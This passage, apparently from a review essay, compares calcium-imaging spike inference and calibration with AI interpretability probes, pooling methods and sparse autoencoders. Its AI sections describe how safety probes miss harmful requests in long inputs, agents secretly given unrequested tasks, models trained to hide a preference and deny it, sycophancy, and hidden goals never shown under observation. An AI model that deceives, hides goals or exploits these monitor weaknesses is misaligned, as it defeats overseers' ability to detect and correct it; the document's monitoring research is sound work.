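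When the team applied the model to the electrode data, most of the multiphasic neurons disappeared, as they had in the imaging data. The model also explained why GCaMP6s imaging wrongly showed more neurons that preferred right licks than left licks, when the two were about equally common in the electrode recordings. Right-preferring neurons more often increased their firing during right trials, while many left-preferring neurons reduced theirs. In the synthetic fluorescence, many of these "ramp-down" neurons no longer showed a preference.

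Slow decay alone would not produce this bias, because a linear indicator delays a rise and a fall equally. The S-shaped curve makes the difference. As an illustration, take one neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second on left trials and jumps from 5 to 20 on right trials, and another that fires at 20 on left trials and drops from 20 to 5 on right trials. Let τ_d be 1 s, ignore the rise time, and scale c so that it equals the firing rate when firing is steady. With c½ = 8 and k = 0.5, the signals on left and right trials differ as follows:

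| Time after the change | Neuron that ramps up | Neuron that ramps down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 63% of the maximum signal | 4% |
| 1.3 s | 80% | 36% |

Leftover calcium keeps the second neuron on the flat top of the curve, where even a large fall in firing barely dims the cell. A faster indicator leaves the flat part sooner. This fits the GCaMP6f imaging, which showed no significant bias towards either side.

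The agreement between the model and the imaging data is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. The team had made the paired recordings in the visual cortex, where firing rates vary less than in the motor cortex, so they could not simply reuse the fitted curve. Instead, for each neuron, they chose the curve that made its synthetic trace most like that of some imaged neuron. This gave the model extra freedom to match the data it was meant to explain. But the general conclusion has independent support, because a forward model also removed most of the mismatch in selectivity that Siegle and colleagues found in the visual cortex.

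Wei and colleagues recommend running published spike recordings through a forward model to see which analyses an indicator is likely to distort. Experimenters can also lengthen the delay in a task to give the old signal time to fade. The gap in multiphasic neurons was smaller with a longer delay.

### Averaging over tokens

Recorded activations have no comparable lag, because copying one token's vector doesn't mix in signal from the previous one. Information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens is part of the model's computation, not an effect of the recording.

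The blurring comes later, when a researcher wants one score for a whole text. A probe can score every token, so the researcher has to combine the scores, which is called pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and a probe for harmful requests gives 0.9 to five of them and 0.02 to the other 995. The mean is

(5 × 0.9 + 995 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.0244

A harmless text in which every token scores 0.02 has a mean of 0.02. Ordinary variation between texts could easily hide a difference this small, even though the probe recognised all five tokens.

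Other methods keep more of a short signal, but some also respond to stray errors. The table compares the text above, which has five high-scoring tokens in a row, with a harmless text of the same length in which one token wrongly scores 0.95.

| Pooling method | Five harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Highest mean over any 10 tokens in a row | 0.46 | 0.11 |
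| Highest value of an exponential moving average | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Attention, with 50 times the usual weight on high-scoring tokens | 0.20 | 0.06 |

An attention-based probe learns how much weight to give each token and then takes a weighted average. The weighting helps, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the important ones. With an assumed weighting factor of 50, the attention score falls from 0.20 to 0.022 if the first text grows to 100,000 tokens, while the maximum score stays at 0.90.

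The exponential moving average is the closest match to a calcium indicator. It updates a running score m after each token with score s:

m(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·m(t−1)

With α = 0.5, as in the table, each token's contribution halves with every new token. The light from a spike in a linear indicator fades by the same rule, although this comparison is an inference from the formulas, and the papers on probes do not make it.

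### Probes on long inputs

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on Claude 3 Sonnet to detect requests for information about biological weapons. Their mean probe, which averaged across tokens, did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. They attributed this to long inputs, in which the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. They kept the same training procedure but scored each token separately, applied a moving average with α = 0.5, and used the highest value of that average. This probe's performance fell between that of two larger classifiers, which used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

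Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a wider range of methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, made by adding code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team's preferred probe computes an attention-weighted average within each run of 10 tokens and reports the highest one. Some of the results were:

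| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention over 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Trained and scored with maximum pooling | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Trained with attention, scored with maximum pooling | 0.0% | 43.97% |

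The researchers had set each probe's alarm threshold on short prompts. Some of the misses may therefore have happened because the threshold no longer suited the scores, and not only because information was lost. A deployed monitor with one threshold for all prompts has the same problem.

Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness, because a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold at random, a prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window reduces this risk, since a harmless token that scores high by chance rarely has high-scoring neighbours.

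Anthropic uses such smoothing on purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that averages scores over 16 tokens during training so that a spurious score on one token doesn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. In use, the probe relies on an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number. On about 7,000 jailbreak conversations (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), smoothing reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining it with a training loss that gives more weight to the most suspicious tokens reduced it further.

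The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts did well on both measures, so averaging with learned weights can work at this length. But training it took 22 times as much compute as training on short prompts alone.

### When averaging helps

Averaging over tokens works poorly when the evidence is confined to a few of them, but it can be one of the best choices when the evidence is spread through the text, just as slow imaging helped to decode a stable preference for a lick direction.

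*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences. The stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and the best probes combined information across tokens using the mean, attention, or a "softmax" average that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. A probe that read only the last token consistently did poorly.

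Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best probing method depends on the behaviour, even within a single model. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. For high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, the best mean probe reached 0.774 and the last-token probes about 0.69. For sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and the mean probes did worst. The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed mainly in their final word, so averaging mixed that word with many uninformative ones.

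Averaging can also perform worse than other readouts in short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that, in texts of at most 512 tokens, a last-token probe had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for maximum pooling and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over only the model's response raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932, so most of the gap between the mean and the last-token probe came from including the prompt.

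Learned weights do not always solve the problem, because a probe can learn to weight the wrong parts of a response. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe did consistently worse than a mean probe, especially on long responses, and stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) only narrowed the gap.

How well a probe works also depends on which layer it reads. Bajwa and Poesio's probes detected deception best at layer 12 of 32, sycophancy at layer 19 and high stakes at layer 20. Reading a single layer omits information instead of blurring it, since a probe at layer 12 cannot detect what the model does not compute until layer 19. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer, and it performed worse when the researchers gave it fewer layers.

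### Recovering lost timing

With a perfectly linear, noiseless indicator, a neuroscientist could recover the firing rate exactly by adding τ times the slope of the trace to its current value. In the example at the start of this section, the trace is at 14.1 after half a second and is falling by 9.1 per second, which gives the correct rate of 5. Noise makes this much harder, because at 30 frames per second, an error of 0.5 in the change between two frames becomes an error of 15 spikes per second. Real indicators are also nonlinear and differ from cell to cell, so neuroscientists can only partly recover the timing.

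Pooling, by contrast, is a choice that a researcher can reverse. The program scores each token before it averages the scores, and Cunningham and colleagues improved their mean probe by combining its scores differently. If nobody saved the scores, a researcher can reproduce the activations by running the same text through the same model, whereas a neuroscientist cannot replay a mouse's trial.

A monitor can also avoid the loss from the start by producing a separate score at each step. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents secretly instructed to do a task the user had not asked for. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything unrequested, and compared the probe's scores when the supplied answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Their best probe, which combines activations from several layers and tokens, separated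 the steps after the hidden task began from all other steps with an AUROC of 98.7% on one benchmark. In an episode that they plot, its score crosses the alarm threshold at the step where the hidden task starts.

Going back to individual tokens may require a new probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a probe trained on the last token of each text lost accuracy when the researchers used it to score every token and kept the highest score. The other positions may still have contained the information, but the probe had not learned to read it there.

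The model can also dilute a signal before any readout does. *LongGuard* (2026) studied six language models that check text for unsafe content, and measured their attention to a short unsafe passage when they classified the text. As harmless filler lengthened the text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, attention to it rose, so length alone did not cause the drop. A probe on the final token could therefore receive a weakened signal even if the activations were recorded perfectly. Scoring the unsafe passage directly avoids dilution by any text that follows it, because in most language models each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

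## Calibrating a readout against known activity

To convert a neuron's calcium trace into a number of spikes, researchers need to know how much light one spike adds in that neuron and how fast the light fades. They don't know either value for most imaged neurons, so they measure both in the few cells where they have recorded spikes and fluorescence together, and assume that other cells behave similarly.

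### Why one trace fits many spike trains

Suppose that ΔF/F jumps by 0.6 and then fades. If the spikes behind the jump arrived almost together and the indicator is linear, then

jump = n × a

where n is the number of spikes and a is the signal from one spike. Three spikes in a cell with a = 0.2 produce the same jump as one spike in a cell with a = 0.6. The problem is underdetermined: there is one equation and there are two unknowns, so the jump alone cannot settle n.

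A longer recording helps somewhat in estimating *a*, the jump in fluorescence from a single spike. If the jumps cluster around 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then *a* is probably 0.2. But noise blurs the clusters, a cooperative indicator makes the steps unequal, and if a neuron always fired in pairs, the estimate of *a* would be twice the true value. A slow drift in the baseline can also look like a low, steady rate of firing.

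Researchers can't simply look up how strongly their indicator responds to a spike. In *A database and deep learning toolbox for noise-optimized, generalized spike inference*, Rupprecht, Carta and colleagues (2021) measured the response to an average spike in neurons of many types and found that it differed widely, even between neurons from the same dataset.

### Recording spikes and fluorescence together

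To obtain ground truth, an experimenter fills a fine glass pipette with salt solution and a red dye, guides it under the microscope to a neuron that contains the green indicator, and applies slight suction until the tip seals against the cell membrane. The pipette records each spike from outside the cell while the microscope films the same cell.

The work is slow, and many recordings are unusable. Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues recorded 213 neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised mice, for 2 to 10 minutes each, and kept 48 after checking both signals for drift, movement and other faults (*Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, 2021). Rupprecht and colleagues pooled their own recordings with published ones, for a total of 298 neurons from mice and zebrafish, about 38 hours of data and nearly half a million spikes. The imaging dataset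 that Siegle and colleagues compared with electrode recordings contained 41,578 neurons, so even the pooled collection is very small compared with the data it has to calibrate.

### Three methods of spike inference

Deconvolution assumes that every spike adds the same response. In its simplest form, the calcium signal c falls by a fixed fraction in each frame and rises when the neuron fires:

c(t) = γ·c(t−1) + s(t)

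Here s(t) is the new activity in frame t, and γ depends on the decay time. For a time constant of 1 second at 30 frames per second, γ is 0.967. The algorithm looks for non-negative values of s that keep c close to the recorded trace. Suppose the trace reads 0.60, 0.58 and 1.16 in three frames in a row. Fading alone would bring the third reading to 0.56, so the algorithm attributes the remaining 0.60 to new activity. If the third frame read 0.50 instead, s would have to be negative, so the algorithm would treat the extra drop as noise. Some versions also penalise activity, which favours a few clear events over many tiny ones, much as the L1 penalty does in an SAE. OASIS, a fast form of deconvolution, is the default in the two most widely used software packages for calcium imaging. Its output rises and falls with the firing rate but does not count spikes.

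MLSpike uses a biophysical model of how calcium rises and clears inside the cell to search for the spike train that makes the recorded trace most probable. For each possible calcium level in each frame, it finds the best spike history that could have led there, then picks the best complete history. An autocalibration routine estimates model parameters such as *a* and the decay time from the neuron's own trace. MLSpike returns a single best spike train, whereas *High-frequency spike inference with particle Gibbs sampling* describes a Bayesian method that also estimates how uncertain the inferred spikes are, which earlier work had largely neglected.

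CASCADE, the method that Rupprecht and colleagues developed, learns the relationship from ground truth instead of from equations. It begins by measuring the noise in the new recording:

ν = median |ΔF/F(t+1) − ΔF/F(t)| / √(frame rate)

A trace that typically changes by 5.5% from one frame to the next, at 30 frames per second, has a ν of about 1. CASCADE then resamples the ground-truth recordings to the new recording's frame rate and adds artificial noise until their ν matches too. It trains a small neural network on these altered recordings to estimate the spike rate in the middle of a window of 64 successive ΔF/F values, then applies the network to the new recording.

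The noise matching was important because a network trained on almost noise-free data registered fluctuations as activity, while one trained on very noisy data gave only a rough estimate even when the recording was clean.

On neurons left out of its training data, CASCADE's estimates correlated better with the true firing rate than those of five other methods, including MLSpike and two implementations of OASIS. But all of the methods underestimated high firing rates, and most missed the same spikes. CASCADE's estimates matched MLSpike's about as closely as they matched the true firing rate.

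Huang and colleagues recommend the common safeguard of running several algorithms on the same data. This can expose programming errors and conclusions that depend on one method, but not a spike that every method misses.

### How many spikes go undetected

Huang and colleagues measured how well they could detect spikes under progressively harder conditions. At first, the neuron almost filled the image, the microscope took about 150 frames per second, and they used the electrode data to build a template of each cell's response. They then discarded pixels and frames until the images resembled ordinary recordings of hundreds of neurons at 30 frames per second. In the last test, they ran three spike inference algorithms without the electrode data, as most laboratories have to.

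The table gives the share of isolated events detected with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a window without spikes. Each range spans the averages for two mouse lines.

| Condition | Single spikes, GCaMP6s | Single spikes, GCaMP6f | Pairs, GCaMP6s | Pairs, GCaMP6f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up, template from electrode | 70–80% | 40–60% | 90–100% | 66–80% |
| Population imaging, template from electrode | 32–43% | 16–21% | 55–89% | 24–42% |
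| Population imaging, no electrode data | often under 10% | often under 10% | about 20–30% | about 20–30% |

Most neurons are silent most of the time, so even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false spikes than correct detections. If a neuron fires six isolated spikes in a minute, 234 of the minute's 240 quarter-second windows contain no spike. At a detection rate of 10%, the algorithm finds 0.6 real spikes per minute on average and reports 2.3 false ones.

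Without electrode data, the close-up images gave only slightly better results than the population images. More light therefore helps little unless the algorithm is also calibrated to the particular cell. Autocalibration improved MLSpike considerably, but it still performed much worse than the detector that used the electrode data. Even that detector missed some spikes, partly because the response to a single spike varied within most cells by more than the random arrival of photons could explain.

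These percentages vary with experimental conditions. The mice were anaesthetised, and their neurons may have contained less indicator than neurons that receive the gene from a virus. In an earlier study that used a virus, close-up imaging detected 99% of single spikes with GCaMP6s and 84% with GCaMP6f. Inference tracks firing rates better than it detects individual spikes. The correlation between inferred and true activity was about 0.4 in 33 ms time bins and approached 0.7 in 500 ms bins. But inference does not restore everything the indicator removes. Wei and colleagues recovered at best about half of the missing multiphasic neurons.

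### Single spikes with GCaMP8

In November 2021, a preprint reported that the new GCaMP8 indicators could reliably show single spikes. Peter Rupprecht, the lead developer of CASCADE, was sceptical. Many studies over the previous two decades had made the same claim for other indicators, and he recounts in *Seeing single action potentials in the brain* that closer inspection had either refuted those claims or shown that they held only in some cells or under unrealistically good conditions. He downloaded the paired recordings behind the preprint, intending to disprove its claim.

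*Spike inference from calcium imaging data acquired with GCaMP8 indicators* (2026) reports that GCaMP8s and GCaMP8m robustly detect isolated spikes in pyramidal neurons of the mouse neocortex at realistic noise levels, while GCaMP6, GCaMP7f and the third GCaMP8 variant, GCaMP8f, do not. Rupprecht had set out to find the opposite, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

The result was mainly due to linearity, though greater brightness or a wider range would also make single spikes easier to detect. A more linear indicator keeps isolated spikes visible. Rupprecht compares the nonlinear response of older GCaMPs to raising the contrast in photo software, which makes a picture more striking but loses fine detail.

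An indicator can be linear in one respect and nonlinear in another. Broussard, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models*, stimulated cells in slices of mouse cerebellum. Two spikes in close succession produced almost exactly twice as much light as one in jGCaMP8f, and more than twice as much in GCaMP6f and jGCaMP7f. But the light from jGCaMP8f faded about three times more slowly after a burst of ten spikes than after a single spike, compared with about 1.5 times more slowly in the older indicators. Recordings from living mice showed the same slowing in jGCaMP8f and, to some extent, in jGCaMP8m.

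An algorithm that assumes a fixed decay time will count this lingering light as further spikes. When Broussard and colleagues ran a linear algorithm on simulated jGCaMP8f data, it detected more and more false spikes as activity increased, often while the fluorescence was fading. So a calibration from isolated spikes may not hold for bursts, even within the same cell.

### Using a calibration on other cells

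Researchers often have to apply a calibration from one cell type to another. CASCADE networks trained on excitatory neurons and tested on inhibitory ones tracked changes in firing rate well but substantially underestimated the absolute rates.

Rupprecht, Fan and colleagues (2025) carried out a more demanding test in *Spike Rate Inference from Mouse Spinal Cord Calcium Imaging Data*, recording ground truth from 21 excitatory and 23 inhibitory neurons in spinal cords removed from mice. These cells fired more steadily than cortical cells, and their GCaMP6s signals faded with time constants of 3.1 and 4.4 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds in a cortical dataset that combined GCaMP6s and GCaMP6f.

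Despite these differences, the standard version of CASCADE, trained mostly on recordings from the cortex, worked reasonably well. In noisy data at 30 frames per second, its median correlation with the true firing rate was about 0.47, compared with about 0.30 for OASIS and 0.25 for raw ΔF/F. Retraining on spinal cord recordings improved the median by 8% for inhibitory neurons and made no significant difference for excitatory ones.

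The absolute rates were less reliable. Standard CASCADE inferred too many spikes in inhibitory neurons and too few in excitatory ones. Intense bursts in excitatory neurons had a median of 13.6 spikes, but standard CASCADE inferred 7.9 and the retrained version inferred 9.4.

The methods were even less accurate at comparing different neurons. The team tested whether they could identify which of two five-second stretches contained more spikes. They were right 74% to 83% of the time when both stretches came from the same neuron, but only 58% to 68% of the time when the stretches came from different neurons (guessing would give 50%). Across pairs of inhibitory neurons, the inferred difference in average firing rate was slightly negatively correlated with the true difference (−0.12). A researcher could therefore reasonably use such data to show that a neuron became more active during a task, but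 not to rank these neurons by activity.

### Labels that depend on the analysis

Most imaging studies have no ground truth at all, and many go beyond spikes to label what each neuron responds to. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons*, tested how stable such labels are. This is the maze experiment, with its 120 ways of analysing the same data, that McDannald discusses. The team imaged 692 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice and gave each neuron a selectivity index:

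SI = (open − closed) / (open + closed)

"Open" and "closed" stand for the neuron's average activity while the mouse was in the open or enclosed arms. A neuron that averages 0.3 in the open arms and 0.1 in the enclosed arms has an index of 0.5. To test whether that could be chance, the program shuffles the data 1,000 times and recalculates the index each time. If the real index falls outside the middle 95% of the shuffled ones, the program classifies the neuron as more active in one kind of arm.

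The 120 analyses were different combinations of five choices. Using continuous traces or discrete calcium events, tracking the mouse's head or its body, and the method of shuffling all had large effects on the labels. Equalising the amount of data from the two kinds of arm had a medium effect, and the width of the time bins had a small one. Only 3.2% of all pairs of analyses agreed on significantly more than 90% of the neurons. Leaving out the moments near a boundary, when the mouse's head and body could be in different arms, raised this to 4.8%.

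The team didn't have the right answers to check the analyses against, so they picked 33 "template" neurons whose preference, or lack of one, was obvious to the eye, and scored each analysis by how many of these it labelled correctly. They also scored robustness, meaning how well an analysis's choices tended to agree with those of the alternatives. Two analyses labelled every template neuron correctly and were among the most robust. When the team repeated the selection on random resamples of the neurons, one of these two came first 81% of the time.

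Both measures are weaker checks than an electrode recording. The template neurons make up 5% of the total and are the easiest cases by design, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on neurons with a mild preference. Robustness scores rise with agreement, but methods can make the same mistakes, as the spike inference algorithms did. McDannald also cautions that the best-scoring settings are specific to this indicator, cell type and maze, and that other laboratories should copy the procedure rather than the settings.

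### What stands in for ground truth in AI

Researchers calibrating a probe or an SAE can record every activation, but they seldom have independent evidence of what it represents. They get this evidence mostly by building cases in which they already know part of what the activations represent.

| Known case | What the researcher knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A network with a planted algorithm or planted features | The computation or the features themselves | Whether ordinary trained networks work in a similar way |
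| A model with a deliberately hidden property | That the property is there, and sometimes when it takes effect | How the activations represent it |
| Inputs that differ in one respect | How the inputs differ | Whether the model represents that difference or something that goes with it |

The closest equivalent to an electrode recording in an AI system is a planted algorithm. A researcher can set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that, for example, one attention component copies the previous token, and then check whether an interpretability method identifies that component. Bal did the same for features with a synthetic network. The better SAE scores 100% on the 22 well-represented features by the usual test of matching directions, but 91% when scored on whether its features respond when they should. Bal could detect this difference only because the true features were known.

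To test a readout of hidden properties, a researcher can train a model to favour one company's products and deny doing so, then check whether the readout reveals the preference. Instructing the model can serve the same purpose with less effort. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their AI agents a secret extra task, so they knew at which step of each episode the task began, much as an electrode gives the time of a spike.

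Matched inputs are the easiest of these cases to produce, and their labels give the least information about the model. For example, Bajwa and Poesio built sycophantic and honest replies from one template. Such pairs rule out many irrelevant differences, such as topic and length, but the researcher knows only that one reply agrees with a false claim. A probe trained on these replies could learn to detect sycophancy, or only the words that tend to end a sycophantic reply in that template.

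A readout can also be tested on a network with random weights, where the known answer is negative because the network has learned nothing for the readout to find. Verbalisers need testing on known cases as much as probes do, since a fluent description may still be wrong.

Interpretability results can also depend on the analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare how neuroscientists and AI interpretability researchers draw conclusions, and argue that every such conclusion depends partly on how the researchers made the measurement. They cite Zhang and Nanda (2024), who found that activation patching results can change depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures success. A test like the one with 120 analyses would be easy to run on an AI model, because the researcher can repeat every variant on identical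 activations.

### Different features from the same activations

Two SAEs can learn different features from the same activations, so even the list of things to label can change from one analysis to the next. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that SAE features are not a unique way of breaking down a model's activity. A set of features is not the correct one merely because it reconstructs the activations well.

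For example, two SAEs can represent the activation (3, 1) differently. One has a feature along each axis, with strengths of 3 and 1. The other has features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length 1, with strengths of about 2.83 and 1.41. Both reconstruct (3, 1) exactly, but a researcher who names the features from the texts that activate them could end up with two different accounts of the model.

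Training normally favours whichever set needs fewer active features, but this preference doesn't always lead to a single solution. For example, the TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 rarely found the same important features twice.

The features of the two SAEs in the example span the same plane, so both SAEs represent the same part of the activation space and differ only in how they divide it. Hu and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in independently trained SAEs, where individual features can be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is the set of all points that a group of features can produce together, such as a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.

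A claim about a subspace is therefore safer than a claim about a single feature, but less informative. For example, "the model represents something about banks in this plane" does not specify which direction stands for money and which for rivers. Before relying on a single feature, a researcher can retrain the SAE several times and check whether the feature reappears.

If two algorithms infer different spike times from the same calcium imaging data, an electrode recording made at the same time could have shown which was right. But there may be no fact about an AI model that makes one of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) right when they disagree about its features.

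### From planted properties to natural ones

The cases that matter most for AI safety are the ones nobody planted, such as a hidden goal that a model picked up during ordinary training. Testing a readout on them directly would require already knowing which models have such a goal. Neuroscientists who doubted that a cortical calibration would work in the spinal cord could record new ground truth there with an electrode, but AI researchers have no comparable way to check for hidden goals that arise by themselves.

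The imaging results give some idea of when an artificial calibration can be trusted. When Rupprecht and colleagues trained CASCADE on 250 simulated neurons, its correlation with true firing rates was 0.05 lower than when they trained it on real recordings. They suspect that the simulation left out some of the natural variation between neurons. Broussard and colleagues measured how the indicator protein itself reacts to calcium, built those reactions into a forward model, and fitted the model to each cell from about 36 seconds of fluorescence. Networks trained on the resulting simulated data inferred spikes better than CASCADE did, even when CASCADE was trained on real jGCaMP8f recordings.

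Simulated ground truth can therefore be better than real ground truth if the simulation is accurate. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI systems come to represent a goal or a habit of deception in their activations during ordinary training. A property planted by a few rounds of extra training or a secret instruction may leave a simpler or more conspicuous trace than one that developed gradually alongside everything else the system learned. If so, a readout that finds every planted property could still miss those that developed in ordinary training.

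Probe calibrations can fail after a much smaller change. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed most cyberattacks in long ones until they added long prompts to its training data. Retraining improved CASCADE in a similar way, but the team could retrain the probe only because they could make long attacks with known labels.

When applied to spinal cord neurons, a new cell type, CASCADE tracked changes in a neuron's activity even when its estimates of the absolute spike rate were wrong. By analogy, a probe's score might rise at the right moment in an unfamiliar model or setting even if the alarm threshold set in the original one is useless. Researchers could test this by reporting both AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and the share of cases missed at a threshold fixed in advance.

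The CASCADE team trained its best general-purpose network on many datasets together, and the network's advantage came from the diversity of the data as well as the amount. An AI researcher could similarly plant a property in a model through instructions, training examples and rewards, then test a probe on a method left out of the probe's training. Failure would be strong evidence that the probe does not work on cases where the property arises naturally, though success would not prove that it does.

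Researchers can test a probe trained on planted examples directly against natural properties that show up in behaviour. For example, models sometimes agree with false claims unprompted, and readers can recognise this sycophancy in the replies. Researchers can then score the probe against those replies. This check does not work for a goal that a model never acts on while being observed.

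## Signals that come from the wrong source

Even a well-calibrated calcium trace can mislead if some of its light came from outside the neuron. The space between cell bodies is filled with neuropil, a mesh of thin fibres that includes axons, which carry spikes away from neurons, and dendrites, which receive their inputs. Many of these fibres belong to other cells, contain the same indicator and brighten when calcium enters them. A two-photon microscope's focal spot is taller than it is wide, so when the microscope is aimed at a cell body, it also collects light from fibres just above and below that body.

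### Light from the surrounding fibres

The usual correction assumes that a fixed share of the surrounding brightness leaks into the neuron's signal:

measured = cell + r × surround

Here "cell" is the neuron's own fluorescence, "surround" is the brightness of a ring of tissue around it, and r is the share that leaks in. The software measures the ring's brightness, multiplies it by r and subtracts the result.

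Suppose a silent neuron's own fluorescence stays at 100 while activity in nearby fibres brightens the ring around it from 80 to 100. If r is 0.7, the measured value rises from 156 to 170, a false ΔF/F of 9%. Subtracting 0.7 times the ring's brightness gives the correct value of 100 at both moments.

The correction is accurate only if the estimate of r is accurate. If the true value is 0.5 and the software uses 0.7, the corrected signal falls from 84 to 80, and the neuron seems to become less active just as its neighbours become more active. If the true value is 0.9, the corrected signal rises from 116 to 120, so some of the false response remains.

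Contamination can do more harm than random noise of the same size, because averaging over many trials doesn't remove it. If the fibres respond to a stimulus every time, averaging makes the false response clearer. Two silent neurons in the same patch of tissue will also seem to fire together, since both of their recorded signals include light from the same fibres. Some newer indicators avoid much of the problem by carrying a tag that keeps them in or near the cell body, which leaves the fibres dark.

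### A signal mostly from outside cell bodies

In fibre photometry, the experimenter lowers an optical fibre about 200 micrometres across into the brain and records the total fluorescence near its tip, without forming an image. The method is simpler than imaging through an implanted lens and works deep in the brains of freely moving mice. However, the recording doesn't separate individual cells, so the experimenter can't correct each cell's signal by subtracting the fluorescence from a ring around it.

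Researchers have usually read this total as the combined spiking of the labelled neurons. *Current approaches to characterize micro- and macroscale circuit mechanisms of Parkinson's disease* describes it as "a signal created by a sum of active neurons". The review's examples come from the striatum, a deep region involved in movement, where photometry showed that the two main types of output neuron became active together as mice began to move.

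In 2022, researchers tested this reading by recording spiking and photometry fluorescence in the mouse striatum at the same time. The two signals behaved differently around lever presses, air puffs and foot shocks. For example, the length of a foot shock significantly affected the peak in spiking but not the peak in fluorescence, though that comparison used only four mice and could have missed a modest effect on fluorescence. In recordings of spontaneous activity from eight mice, photometry reflected only a small proportion of the changes in spiking.

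The slow indicator, GCaMP6s, could have caused some of this mismatch, so the team repeated the comparison with the slope of the fluorescence, which removes much of the lag. The slope still differed from spiking around the same events.

To find the source of the photometry signal, researchers filmed the mouse striatum through a miniature head-mounted microscope and averaged each whole image to simulate that signal. They compared the result with traces from individual cell bodies and from patches of the same size spread across the image. The simulated signal followed changes in brightness that extended across the whole field. Cell bodies slightly out of focus might have produced this diffuse signal, so the team also imaged three neighbouring planes with a two-photon microscope, masked the cell bodies in each, and found that out-of-focus cells contributed little. The researchers concluded that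 most of the photometry signal in the striatum comes from outside cell bodies, and that the signal does not reflect changes in calcium caused by spiking.

Calcium can enter a neuron's dendrite when the neuron receives input, even if the input is too weak to make the neuron fire. A brighter signal might therefore mean that the neurons received more input without firing more often.

Output neurons in the striatum send spikes along long axons to other regions. Lipton, Tamimi and colleagues (2025), in *Axonal correlates of striatal calcium transients measured by fiber photometry*, recorded photometry from the striatum and from two of those regions in the same freely moving mice. The signals in the striatum and the target regions were strongly correlated for both types of output neuron. The team concludes that photometry does capture activity that travels out along the axons.

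Both sets of findings could be right. Spikes can travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, so light from outside the cell body may still be due to spiking. Strong input also makes a neuron more likely to fire, so a signal that mostly reflected input would still tend to rise and fall with output. Both experiments also had weaknesses. Lipton and colleagues compared one calcium signal with another, and slow indicators smooth both, which can make them look more alike. The 2022 team recorded actual spikes, but electrodes detect only the nearest neurons, while a fibre collects light from many more. A rise in the striatal photometry signal is therefore reasonable evidence that a population became more engaged, but weaker evidence that it fired more.

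### Overlapping directions in a network

Nothing leaks into a recording of a language model's activations. But mixing can occur when a readout reduces thousands of numbers to a single score. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

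x = Σ aⱼ fⱼ

where x is the activation, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is its strength, which is usually zero. A linear readout with direction w then gives

w·x = Σ aⱼ (w·fⱼ)

Suppose that every direction has length 1, that w points exactly along the target feature, and that an unrelated feature overlaps it by 0.1. With only these two features active,

score = target + 0.1 × other

If the other feature has a strength of 10 and the target is absent, the score is 1, the same as if the target were present at strength 1. The formula has the same form as the neuropil formula, with the overlap in place of r. This comparison is an inference from the two equations.

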